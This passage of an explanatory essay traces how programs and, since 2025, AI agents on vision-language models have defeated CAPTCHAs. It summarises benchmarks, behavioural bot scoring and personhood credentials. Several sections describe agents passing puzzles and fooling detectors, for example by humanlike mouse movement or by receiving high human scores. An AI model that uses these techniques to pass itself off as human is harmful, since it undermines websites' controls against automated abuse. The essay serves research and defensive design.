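These rates are lower than Google's 99.8%, but the researchers had a different aim. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* points out that people can read a style of CAPTCHA they have never seen before, and the researchers wanted a program that could generalise in the same way. Ordinary neural networks did this badly. Their accuracy fell sharply when the letters were slightly further apart than in the training images. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, the researchers' model beat deep neural networks while using a 300th of the training data. By 2017, nobody seriously doubted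 that programs could read distorted text, and the interesting question was how few examples they needed.

### The audio alternative

Many sites also offer blind visitors a recording of letters or digits, usually with noise over it. The designers assumed that the noise would defeat speech recognition, and it did defeat general-purpose software. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell describe a 2009 experiment with eBay's audio puzzle in which a state-of-the-art speech recogniser got no more than 1% correct, while a classifier trained on the puzzle itself got more than 75%. A year earlier, another group had reported up to 71% on audio puzzles.

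When a site offers a choice of puzzles, an attacker can pick the easier one. Google eventually limited how many audio puzzles a visitor could solve, according to *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024).

### From letters to photographs

Google released reCAPTCHA v2 in 2014, a year after its own researchers had used a program to read the old version almost perfectly. Many visitors only had to tick a box. Those whose browsing history and behaviour did not pass the system's checks had to pick out, say, every square with a bus in it from a grid of photographs. The design relied on programs being worse at recognising everyday objects than at reading text. That assumption was already doubtful, because neural networks had become much better at classifying photographs since 2012. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) also cites an attack from about 2010 that beat the common image CAPTCHAs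 of the time.

The grids lasted two years before Suphannee Sivakorn, Jason Polakis and Angelos Keromytis broke them in 2016, using existing image-recognition technology to label the photographs and then matching the labels to the question. *Dazed & Confused* gives their pass rate as 70.8%, at about 19 seconds per puzzle. Google responded by replacing its simple pictures with busier street scenes, in which the object might be small or half hidden. Programs that assigned one label to a whole picture did poorly on these, and by 2020 researchers had switched to object detectors, which find and outline each object in a scene.

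Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich took YOLO, an object detector that anyone can download, and trained it further on about 14,000 labelled pictures. It passed all 100 runs on Google's demonstration page, and they reported solving 100% of the puzzles, compared with 68–71% in earlier work.

The earlier figure of 70.8% is the share of puzzles solved, while the 100% is the share of runs in which the program eventually got in, however many puzzles Google set it first. The detector's first choice of object was right for 82.4% of pictures. On one kind of grid, it could recognise only 9 of the 13 objects that came up, so it skipped the rest.

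The number of puzzles per run depended heavily on things unrelated to vision. When the program clicked without moving the mouse, it had to solve an average of 19.2 puzzles before Google let it in. With humanlike mouse movements, the average fell to 8.4. When the team also gave it a real person's cookies and browsing history, the average fell to 2.7. The image-recognition software was the same throughout. A human volunteer under the same conditions needed 3.5. The difference between the volunteer and the program was not statistically significant, and with only one volunteer it would not have shown much about people in general.

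By then the photo puzzles were a fallback. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, introduced some years earlier, scores visitors on their behavior instead of setting a puzzle, but many sites still send suspicious visitors to the photo grids. Breaks of reCAPTCHA have continued since. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes one that cost nothing and needed no training on the puzzles.

### How long the puzzles lasted

The table lists the breaks for which a paper gives a pass rate. "By" means that the scheme was already in use when researchers tested it, and that the papers do not give a starting date.

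| Scheme | Deployed | First published break | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy (Yahoo) | 2000–2002 | 2003, in the press 2002 | 92% |
| Gimpy | Yahoo declined it | 2003, in the press 2002 | 33% |
| Google, early text | by 2004 | 2004 | 4.9% |
| Yahoo, random characters | August 2004 | 2004 | 45.7% |
| eBay, audio | by 2009 | 2009 | over 75% |
| eBay, text | by 2011 | 2011 | 43% |
| Baidu, overlapping letters | by 2011 | 2011 | 5% |
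| Google, later text | 2007 or earlier | none by 2011 | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2011 text | by 2011 | 2012 | 40.4% |
| Baidu, hollow letters | 2011–2013 | 2013 | 51% |
| reCAPTCHA, hardest text | by 2013 | 2013 | 99.8% of words |
| reCAPTCHA v2, photographs | 2014 | 2016 | 70.8% |

Where we know even roughly when a puzzle was introduced and when it was broken, it lasted between a few months and about two years. But Google's later text puzzles and Microsoft's arcs lasted four years or more. There is no sign that the intervals got shorter between 2000 and 2016, which is surprising given how much machine learning improved. One reason is that the designs changed too, so each interval measures how long a new puzzle lasted against a new attacker.

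Erosion, a test's loss of power to separate the groups it was built to tell apart, is easier to see in the work each break took. Mori and Malik designed their method around a known list of words. Chellapilla and Simard could reuse their neural network but had to write a new segmentation routine for almost every scheme. Decaptcha handled seven schemes without a new algorithm, and the 2014 program handled eight without changing its settings. Ten years later, Plesner and colleagues started from a general-purpose detector that others had built.

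The dates in the table may also be later than the first successful attacks. A spammer with a working program has good reason to keep it secret, and researchers publish slowly. Newspapers covered Mori and Malik's work months before the paper came out, and Vicarious took four years to explain its method. The date of a published break is therefore the latest the puzzle could have failed, and nobody knows how much earlier it really did. The table is also biased in the other direction, because researchers seldom write papers about puzzles they could not break. Google's later text puzzle is included only because Decaptcha was tested on 14 other schemes at the same time.

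There is also no agreed pass rate at which a CAPTCHA counts as broken. Chellapilla and Simard wanted programs to succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, a figure based on the relative costs of an automatic attempt and of paying a person. EZ-Gimpy already failed that standard when Yahoo introduced it, because a program that picked one of its 561 words at random would be right about 18 times in 10,000. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell thought this standard too strict and set the threshold at 1%. Whether a CAPTCHA reaches that threshold can depend on whether the rate covers all puzzles or only those attempted. Decaptcha attempted only 30% of Skyrock's puzzles, and if its 2% pass rate is a share of those, it passed about 0.6% of all the puzzles it was given, which is below the threshold.

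*A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021), on a rival to reCAPTCHA, set a target success rate above 50%. It assumed an attacker with one small computer and one IP address, who can tolerate few failures. An attacker with thousands of machines can do well with a much lower success rate. If 50% were the threshold for every attack, only five of the twelve schemes in the table would count as broken.

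## How CAPTCHAs were redesigned for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Until 2024, researchers usually broke CAPTCHAs by building a program for one kind of puzzle. Even the ready-made object detector that Plesner and colleagues used needed further training on the objects in Google's photo grids, and it could not have solved a puzzle that involved adding up dice. Websites could therefore delay attackers by switching to a new type of puzzle, because attackers then had to collect new examples.

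An AI agent can attempt a new puzzle without any examples because it runs on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text and was trained on large amounts of both. The agent takes a screenshot of the page, reads the instructions, decides where to click or drag, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. Designers have to write instructions that a new user can follow within seconds, and agents can now use those instructions too.

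### One solver for many puzzles

In 2025, Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented Halligan, an agent for visual CAPTCHAs that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It passed 60.7% of 2,600 challenges from 26 types, with no training on any of them. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes Halligan as treating each puzzle as a search, in which the model tries possible actions until one seems to meet the goal. Halligan took a median of 21.8 seconds per challenge and cost $2.40 per 100 solutions.

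Halligan passed reCAPTCHA v2's photo grids 68.0% of the time. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis had reached 70.8% in 2016, but on easier pictures and with software they built for those grids. General-purpose models do nearly as well, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaching 60% in Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. Halligan's pass rate fell by 15 to 50 percentage points when researchers added visual noise or advertising banners.

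*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on 225 puzzles of 20 types, presented on live web pages. A program has to click, drag or hold down a button to solve them, rather than just name the answer. In "Bingo", the visitor swaps two squares of a grid to complete a line. In "Place Dot", the visitor marks the end of a car's route, normally to within 15 pixels. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0% at the first attempt (Pass@1), and the other five models in the original test scored between 5% and 20%.

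The team also estimated how many mental and physical steps each puzzle takes, and got an average of 2.94. People and o3 divided the work differently, according to *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work. A person asked to click icons in order thinks of finding the sequence and clicking it. o3 listed recognising the first icon, remembering it, clicking it, checking the result, and so on for each icon, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

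### The same puzzles a few months later

By the end of 2025, models could solve some of the 20 types reliably but still failed at others. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025) tested seven models on 18 of the types, presented as still images, so a model only had to state its answer, such as the coordinates of a click. The average Pass@1 was 42.3%, and GPT-5 reached 59.4%. "Select Animal", which asks for pictures of a particular animal, and "Path Finder", which requires tracing a route, averaged above 60%. "Place Dot", "Dice Count" and four other types stayed below 20%, even with prompts rewritten for each task.

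The models' written reasoning shows what went wrong on the hard puzzle types. In one dice puzzle, GPT-5 correctly stated that only the top faces count, then gave a total of 92 when the answer was 69. In a "Place Dot" puzzle, it described following the green path to its end, then chose a point more than 700 pixels away. Wang and colleagues concluded that designers should rely on exact positions, order and counting instead of recognition. When they rebuilt "Select Animal" this way, the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to 0%. But a CAPTCHA must also be solvable by people, and more people may also fail a puzzle that requires precise clicking and counting.

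Wang and colleagues counted a CAPTCHA type as broken when the models' average pass rate exceeded 40%. On a website that allows retries, a solver with a 40% pass rate would get through within three attempts 78% of the time, assuming each attempt is independent. Under the 1% threshold used by Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell, nearly all of the 18 types would count as broken.

In February 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld*, which several of the same researchers had released nine months earlier, had become too easy for models. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed "Select Animal" 100% of the time, and that leading models passed "Bingo" 80–90% of the time. These scores are for single puzzle types, so they cannot be compared directly with o3's 40.0%, which is an average over all 20 types.

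To find out why "Bingo" puzzles had become easy, the team followed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as it solved one. The agent took a screenshot and wrote out the grid row by row. It then went through the possible swaps until one completed a line, clicked the two squares and submitted its answer. Once the agent has read the grid correctly, it needs only a short search through the possible moves, and it can check each move before making it. The same is true of most puzzles that require a match, a sum or a choice among a few options.

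### Puzzles aimed at the weaknesses of agents

Liu and colleagues decided not to make the old puzzles harder. They designed 27 new families of puzzle around five things that people do easily and agents do badly:

| What agents do badly | Example from the new families |
|---|---|
| Working out the structure of a scene | Find the pictures that do not match an object's reflection |
| Combining evidence over time | Count circles that show up only through the movement of the dots |
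| Counting exactly | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
| Remembering something that is no longer visible | Follow a die along a path and give the number on top at the end |
| Turning a decision into the right movement | Drag the pieces of a jigsaw into place |

With the moving dots, people see the circles at once because the eye picks out a patch that moves differently from its surroundings. An agent that works from separate screenshots can't find the circles in any one of them, because each shows only random dots.

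A script generates both the puzzles and their answers for 25 of the 27 families, which gives a website an almost unlimited supply. The benchmark is a sample of 519 puzzles. People with a background in computing passed 98.8% of the puzzles they tried, in about 31 seconds each. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, passed 5.9%. Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 3.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models passed 1.3% or less.

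The gap is this wide partly because of how the team chose the families. For each candidate, they made 20 trial puzzles and kept the family only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of them and people passed more than 90% of a smaller sample. Gemini 3 Flash was therefore bound to do badly. The team did not use the other models to filter families, so those models' scores are better evidence that agents of that period shared these weaknesses. The ranking of the agents is unreliable, though. GPT-5.2 attempted only 135 of the puzzles, because of the expense, and solved eight (5.9%), so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%.

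The human pass rate also depends on who takes the test. Eight people without a computing background passed 85.2% of the CAPTCHAs, and the lowest scorer, who was over 80 years old, passed 66.7%. For the general public, the gap is therefore closer to 79 points than to the 93 reported on the project's website.

Many of the failures had little to do with vision. On one jigsaw puzzle, the agent looked at the right part of the page but clicked "Submit" at its sixth step without ever dragging a piece. Longer reasoning helped only slightly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest, where it produced about 18,500 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning.

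The team then gave Gemini 3 Flash one hint for each puzzle family, written by another model that had read the puzzle's code. The overall pass rate doubled to 6.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from "Red Dot", where the visitor must click dots as they appear. Its pass rate rose from 15% to 100%, so the model could already do the task but had lacked a workable method. The hints did not help with most other families, and a website could retire "Red Dot". But attackers can write hints too, so a score measured without them overstates how well a CAPTCHA resists attack.

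The new puzzles were already broken by the 1% standard when they were released. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks would be unprofitable, because running GPT-5.2 cost them $3,122, at least $6 a puzzle. They also report that the models with the most reasoning took 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle, by which time any website would have timed out. But an attacker would choose a cheaper model. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50, about 1.3 cents each. At a pass rate of 3.2%, each success cost about 40 cents, which would stop someone who wants a million free e-mail accounts but not someone who wants a hundred concert tickets to resell.

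The models in this test date from the end of 2025. In March 2026 Liu and colleagues still listed only those models on the project's website, and the companies have since released stronger ones. The 5.9% is therefore a baseline for measuring how much effectiveness the puzzles lose over time, and is little help in predicting how well they would work in December 2026.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

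Depending on the benchmark, the best agents of 2025 and 2026 pass anything from 6% to 90% of CAPTCHAs:

| Test | How the researchers chose the puzzles | What counts as a pass | Best solver | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halligan | 26 types of visual CAPTCHA | Right answer | Halligan with GPT-4o | 60.7% |
| *Open CaptchaWorld* | 20 modern types | Right answer on a live page | o3 | 40.0% |
| *COGNITION* | 18 of those 20 types | Right answer to a still image | GPT-5 | 59.4% |
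| *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | New types that one model had failed | Right answer on a live page | GPT-5.2 | 5.9% |
| *MirrorCAPTCHA* | 18 types found on real websites | Right answer, weighted by how common the type is | A small model trained on CAPTCHAs | 49.6% |
| *HLL* | 10 types of interaction | Right answer on a live page | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% |
| *HLL*, with traces | 8 of those 10 types | Right answer reached in an acceptable way | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% |

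*MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 puzzles based on the CAPTCHAs an agent would meet on the open web. To identify them, the researchers had an agent explore the sign-up and login pages of 10,000 popular websites, and it found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of them. They sorted these into 18 types and simulated random walks from site to site to estimate how often a visitor would come across each type. Two kinds of photo grid, with 9 or 16 squares, account for 71% of the estimated encounters. The final score weights each type by its share of those encounters.

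On this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.2%. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 49.6% after Wu and colleagues trained it on 370,000 artificial CAPTCHAs. Its lead comes almost entirely from the 16-square grids, where it solved 45% and Gemini solved 15%. If all 18 types counted equally, Gemini would come first with 41%, and the trained model would drop to 36%. The weighted score is needed to judge whether a website is safe, but the unweighted score better measures the range of things a model can do. Other researchers have since produced similar training datasets, such as *CaptchaArena* (2026).

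The low score on the 16-square grids partly reflects strict marking, because a single mistake fails the whole answer. Wu and colleagues also measured how close each answer came to being right, and by that measure Gemini scored 70% on the same grids, usually choosing most of the correct squares.

The software that connects a model to the page can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.8% on *MirrorCAPTCHA* with software that treats a picture as a single object, and 23.6% with software that can move the mouse to any point on the screen. With the first, the model could not click on a point inside a picture or drag part of it, so it scored zero on every puzzle that required either action. It also got stuck in loops on the photo grids.

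Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.2% of the *COGNITION* puzzles as still images. On the live pages of *Open CaptchaWorld*, which have mostly the same types of puzzle, it solved 25.0% with ordinary browser software. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 46.8% by changing only the software around the model, which eliminated about 29% of the failures.

A third reason for the disagreement is that some tests also grade how the agent reached its answer. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"). On clean pages, where only the answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Distracting or deceptive content around the puzzle lowered Claude's average to 79.2% but didn't change GPT-5.4's. Harder versions of five of the puzzles lowered Claude's average to 62.0% and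 those of Gemini and GPT-5.4 to below 40%.

The largest drop came when the benchmark also checked the action trace, the record of the agent's clicks, drags and changes to the page. A correct answer then counted only if the agent reached it through actions that fit the puzzle. For instance, the agent had to move a slider to its destination with a plausible drag. On the eight puzzle types that allow this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, behind both of its main rivals. Its success rate at restoring scrambled pictures fell from 96.5% to zero.

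Song and colleagues take this as a sign that agents cannot yet stand in for people on protected websites. But their main results cover only models, so they do not show that people would do better. A person who uses a trackpad or has a tremor might fail some of the trace checks too. It is also unclear how long the checks would remain effective, since humanlike mouse movements had already helped Plesner and colleagues' program get past Google's CAPTCHA with fewer puzzles.

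When only the answer counts, the weaknesses in AI agents that Wang and colleagues advised designers to exploit are already shrinking. No agent in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, which tested models from 2025, passed more than 4% of the puzzles in which a slider moves a piece into its gap. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the sliders in *HLL* and 65% of the harder version. The two sets of sliders differ, so this is not an exact measure of progress, but exact positioning no longer looks like a safe basis for a CAPTCHA.

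### Scoring behaviour instead of answers

Many websites had stopped relying on puzzles well before agents arrived. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which dates to 2018 (Agrawal, *Guilty until proven human*), scores each visitor on mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history. The website decides how to respond to a low score, for example by blocking the visitor or asking for another form of proof. Cloudflare's Turnstile also runs its checks in the background and rarely asks for more than a click. Banks use similar systems to detect fraud, and one supplier, BioCatch, records 3,000 measurements of behaviour in each session.

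This kind of score does not meet the Carnegie Mellon group's definition of a CAPTCHA, because it depends partly on attackers not knowing what it measures. But the operator can change the scoring at any time without redesigning anything a visitor sees, and most people never have to solve a puzzle.

The scores were good at catching scripts, which send requests without moving a mouse or opening a normal browser. But agents use real browsers and click buttons. In a demonstration from Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, reCAPTCHA v3 gave a high human score to Operator, an OpenAI agent that browses the web.

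Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five of these systems: reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro and Roundtable's own Proof of Human. They detected between 33% and 87% of agents, and systems that combined behaviour with information about the device did best. Roundtable sells one of the five and chose the agents, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. A detection rate is also hard to judge without the share of people wrongly flagged, because a system that rejected every visitor would detect 100% of agents.

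Nobody can calculate the detection rate on a real website. Detection systems count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026), so they record an agent that passes for a person as a person. Roundtable could calculate its percentages only because it ran the agents itself.

Puzzle vendors dispute that their products are obsolete. hCaptcha (2026) wrote in February that its CAPTCHAs remain effective because they make attacks slower and more expensive, even when programs can solve them. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument about expense is sound, because a puzzle that costs a few cents to solve still discourages anyone who earns less than that from each account. However, a website can no longer tell from a solved puzzle whether the visitor was a person or a program.

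Another approach still sets a task but judges visitors by how they answer rather than whether they are right. Psychologists have long known that people make errors and hesitate in predictable places. In the Stroop test, for example, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they slow down when the word names a different colour. A program can answer just as accurately without slowing down, but its even pace would show that it isn't human.

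Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* describes CogCAPTCHA30, which applies this idea to the original CAPTCHA and 29 classic tasks from cognitive psychology. The test examines how a visitor does each task instead of the answer. Better models would not automatically defeat it, because getting more answers right does not make a program's timing or mistakes more humanlike.

A program can learn to imitate the process, though. *Process Matters more than Output* (2026), the paper on CogCAPTCHA30, reports that models imitated human behaviour better after training on records of how people did the tasks, but that the advantage shrank on tasks they had not trained on. A website with a large and changing set of tasks would therefore be harder to fool than one with a single task. Attackers would again have to collect examples for each new type of task, as they did before agents arrived.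 This protection would weaken if future models learned to imitate people in general, and nobody has shown that they cannot.

### Credentials for people and devices

The most radical alternative is to stop testing visitors and have a third party vouch for them. With a device credential, a phone's maker confirms that a request comes from a genuine device, and the website receives a cryptographic token that does not identify the owner. Apple has offered such tokens since 2022. They make fraud more expensive, because an attacker who wants to look like a thousand visitors may need many real phones. But the token does not show who or what is operating the phone.

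A personhood credential is meant to close that gap. An organisation checks once that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential, perhaps by meeting them or examining an official document. The holder can then prove to any website that they have a credential without revealing their name, and the website can limit each holder to one account. *Problems*, a web page about proof of personhood, quotes a judgement that CAPTCHAs are "inadequate against sophisticated AI" and that strict identity checks are too intrusive for many purposes. Personhood credentials are supposed to be a middle option between the two.

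Credentials do not depend on a difference in ability between people and AI, so better models do not weaken them the way they weaken puzzles. However, *Problems* warns that AI can now also pass identity checks that rely on a photo of an identity card and a selfie. After a credential is issued, its owner can sell it, lend it or give it to an agent. A limit of one account per person still reduces the damage from any single sale, which a puzzle cannot do.

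Some websites now want agents as customers, so a test that blocks all non-humans doesn't suit them. Fortune reports that Visa, Stripe, DoorDash and other companies have released command-line tools for agents, and that about a quarter of developers now design their programming interfaces mainly for agents. More than half of the developers also worry about agents getting in without permission. These companies need to know who an agent works for and what its owner has allowed it to do. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests so that a website can verify who runs it. A spammer's agent will omit the signature and pose as a person, so the website still needs a way to handle unsigned requests.

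## What passing a puzzle shows about ability

When Mori and Malik's program read Yahoo's distorted words, the people who had designed the puzzle welcomed the news. Von Ahn and colleagues had argued that a CAPTCHA built on a useful AI problem creates a "win-win situation". Either nobody breaks it, and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves the AI problem by doing so. If this is right, every break also shows that a program can do something no program could do before.

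Some CAPTCHA breaks revealed a new ability, but many others used a shortcut, a way to pass a test without the ability the test is meant to require.

### The win-win argument

The argument needs four premises:

1. The AI problem behind the puzzle is hard.
2. The puzzles on the website are instances of that problem.
3. Anyone who has a program that passes the puzzle can use it to solve the problem.
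4. A solution to the problem is useful for something besides passing CAPTCHAs.

CAPTCHAs differ from most cryptography in that a program able to break them would be useful for other things. A fast way to factor large numbers would mainly help people break codes, whereas a program that recognises distorted pictures would have many legitimate uses. Von Ahn and colleagues work out one of these in detail. Alice wants to hide a message to Bob in ordinary pictures, but a censor slightly distorts every picture to destroy anything hidden in it. Alice and Bob share a secret key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to whatever a picture shows. To send a 1, Alice picks a picture at random and sends it if the key assigns it a 1. Otherwise she picks another and sends that, whatever its value.

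Bob needs a program that can recognise the distorted pictures. If it recognises a fraction δ of them, and two random pictures show the same thing with probability c, he gets the right bit from each picture with probability 1/2 + δ(1 − c)/4. With δ = 0.8 and c close to zero, that probability is 70%. If Alice uses 25 pictures for each bit and Bob takes the majority result, he gets the bit right about 98% of the time. A program that broke the CAPTCHA would therefore let Alice and Bob communicate secretly.

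For a puzzle like Yahoo's, where the reduction is trivial, the second premise is the weak point. When researchers agree that reading distorted text is hard, they mean any text with any distortion that a person can read through. A website's puzzle program produces a much narrower range of images, which may share some regularity that distorted text in general lacks. A program that exploits this regularity has solved the website's version of the problem, but that version was never hard, and the solution may be useless for anything else.

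Von Ahn and colleagues warned that the distortions must defeat simple checks, such as comparing the colours in two pictures. They also admitted that nobody had proved that a program that passes Yahoo's puzzle could read text distorted in other ways, and they urged researchers to look for methods that generalise. Spammers, however, will use any method that works, whether or not it generalises.

### Counting pixels instead of reading

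Jeff Yan and Ahmad El Ahmad, two security researchers at Newcastle University, looked for regularities of this kind. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* mentions their earlier program, which solved almost 100% of the puzzles from Captchaservice.org, a service that generated CAPTCHAs for other websites. The best OCR software on the market could not read these puzzles. The distortion slid each column of pixels up or down and each row sideways, so a letter's shape changed every time. But sliding pixels does not change their number. An A nearly always had the same number of pixels, and most letters had a number that no other letter shared. The program separated the letters, counted the pixels in each and looked up the answer in a table, with an extra check for pairs such as J and L that had the same count.

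The program could not have read the same letters in a different font, because the counts would have changed. Anyone who saw only its pass rate would have wrongly thought that programs had become much better at reading.

Microsoft's puzzle, which added arcs that could pass for pieces of letters, was a more serious target. Yan and El Ahmad studied 100 examples and found that thick arcs tended to have few pixels and lie near the edge of the image. Unlike an A or an 8, the arcs never formed a closed loop. The puzzle also always had exactly eight characters. Their program cut the image wherever a column was empty, then filled each connected shape with its own colour to group its pixels. It discarded shapes that looked like arcs, including any with 50 pixels or fewer and no loop.

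The program correctly separated the characters in more than 90% of 500 new examples, taking about 80 milliseconds for each. Yan and El Ahmad estimated that with a neural network to read the separated characters, an attacker would pass over 60% of the puzzles, far above the designers' limit of one in 10,000. The attack showed that Microsoft's arcs were easy to tell from its letters. It did not advance the reading of single characters, which Chellapilla and colleagues had already shown networks could do, or solve segmentation in general, which was still difficult in handwriting, for example.

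The flooding step alone did work on some Google puzzles. It separated the letters in 12 of 100, enough for an estimated pass rate of 8.7%. It succeeded whenever Google's program happened to leave gaps between the letters, so this result also reflected how companies designed puzzles.

### Telling cats from dogs

In 2007, *Asirra*, a paper by the Microsoft researchers Elson, Douceur and colleagues, described a CAPTCHA that used photographs instead of text. Visitors had to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. Petfinder, a pet adoption website, supplied more than three million labelled photographs. People passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The designers expected programs to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, "barring a major advance in machine vision". Tossing a coin for each photograph would succeed once in 4,096 attempts, so the designers must also have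 assumed other safeguards, presumably limits on repeated guessing.

They had made some effort to check that the problem was hard. Their own program, which compared the mix of colours in each photograph, was right 56.9% of the time. After surveying the research and asking vision experts at Microsoft, they concluded that getting above 60% would be difficult without a significant advance.

About five months later, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) reported a program that classified 82.7% of the photographs correctly, enough to pass 10.3% of the 12-photo challenges. The program divided each photograph into a grid, recorded which colours appeared in each cell, and compared the photograph with a set of texture samples, each five pixels square. A standard machine-learning method then learned from 8,000 labelled Asirra photographs which colours and textures went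 with cats and which with dogs. The program was 77.1% accurate using colour alone and 80.4% accurate using texture alone.

The experts had probably misjudged how hard the puzzle was, although by the designers' own standard the program's success was a significant advance in machine vision. The program had no representation of an ear or a muzzle, and it used techniques that were available when the experts gave their opinion. Still, it used what was in the pictures, and its success showed that colour and texture reveal more about an animal than people had thought. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the result does not show how well the program would have done on other pictures of cats and dogs.

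In a later attack, described in *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs*, Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez (2009) classified 24,998 Asirra photographs by file size. Their program answered "dog" if the file was larger than 32,137 bytes and "cat" otherwise. It was right 57.8% of the time, slightly more often than the designers' colour program. This accuracy is too low to be much of a threat alone, but the program achieved it without analysing what the pictures showed. The leak was also hard to close. The researchers still got 56.9% when they replaced file size with other statistics of the raw data, and 54.2% after they dropped the best of those statistics as well.

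In *Cats and Dogs* (2012), Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues described a program they built to identify 37 breeds of pet. To tell the two species apart, it looked for a cat's or a dog's face, which it represented as a set of parts joined by flexible connections. The researchers trained it on photographs from other websites and used Asirra only as a test. It classified 92.9% of Asirra's photographs correctly, compared with 94.2% of the test photographs in their own collection. Because accuracy barely dropped on pictures from a new source, the program could not have been relying on a quirk of Petfinder's files. It had a real but limited ability to tell cats from dogs. It looked for faces because the same kind of model did poorly at finding whole animals, whose bodies bend too much.

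| Program | What it used | Photographs classified correctly | Chance of passing a 12-photo challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 50% | 0.02% |
| Asirra's designers | Mix of colours | 56.9% | 0.1% |
| Hernandez-Castro and colleagues | File size | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| Golle | Colours and textures in each part of the picture | 82.7% | 10.3% |
| Parkhi and colleagues | Shape of the face | 92.9% | 42% |

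A high score can also come from a shortcut, though this table might suggest otherwise. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also attacked HumanAuth, a CAPTCHA that asks which photographs show natural scenes. It came with only 113 photographs and disguised them by printing a faint logo at a random position on each. The researchers made 20,000 of these disguised copies, trained a program on some and tested it on the rest. It classified 92.7% correctly, almost exactly the score of Parkhi and colleagues' program on Asirra. But the training set included other copies of the same photographs, so the program mostly had to recognise pictures it had been trained on. That was enough for an attacker, since the site had no other pictures, but the score is almost no evidence of whether the program could recognise a natural scene.

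### A server that gave the same answer twice

An attacker can also exploit the way a website delivers the puzzle, without making the puzzle itself any easier. In a 2007 paper, *The AI Hardness of CAPTCHAs does not imply Robust Network Security*, Caine and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo examined the CAPTCHA on tickets.com, an American ticket seller. Buyers had to type a seven-digit number shown in a varying font over a mesh of lines.

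The sales server chose the number and sent it in encrypted form to the buyer's browser, which passed it on to a second server that drew the picture. The second server kept no record of past requests, so a program could send the same encrypted message any number of times and get a new picture of the same number each time.

Caine and Hengartner wrote a simple program that compared each digit with ten stored examples. From one picture, it got an average of 5.4 of the seven digits right. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got all seven right only about 16% of the time. But it could request more pictures of the same number and choose its most common guess for each digit. In 40 simulated attacks on downloaded pictures, it found the number every time. On average it needed 7.2 pictures and just under ten seconds, and the site allowed 60.

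The jump from roughly 16% to 100% came entirely from the flaw in the server. Reading a number from one cluttered picture may have been hard, but the site in effect let visitors read it from as many pictures as they wanted. Caine and Hengartner concluded that a good CAPTCHA needs a hard AI problem, but that a hard problem is not sufficient. They fixed the flaw by having the second server choose the number, without making the pictures harder to read. YouTube had a similar bug, which let a visitor get new pictures of the same answer for a few minutes by clicking "Can't read?".

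Caine and Hengartner agreed with von Ahn and colleagues that breaking CAPTCHAs benefits both AI and security. Their own attack taught website operators something about security, but it matched digits by a standard technique, so vision researchers learned nothing from it.

### When a pass is evidence of ability

A website's operator has no reason to care how a bot got in, but for anyone who wants to know what programs can do, the method matters more than the pass rate. The pixel counter passed nearly every puzzle even though it could not read. Parkhi and colleagues' program would have failed most Asirra challenges at the first attempt, but it could tell cats from dogs in photographs from any source.

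The breaks that showed a general ability used methods that also worked on material unrelated to the CAPTCHA. Google's neural network read house numbers before anyone tried it on reCAPTCHA, and Vicarious tested its model on text in photographs. Halligan passed 26 types of puzzle using a language model that nobody had trained on them. In these cases the evidence of ability came mainly from the other material, and the CAPTCHA added one more test.

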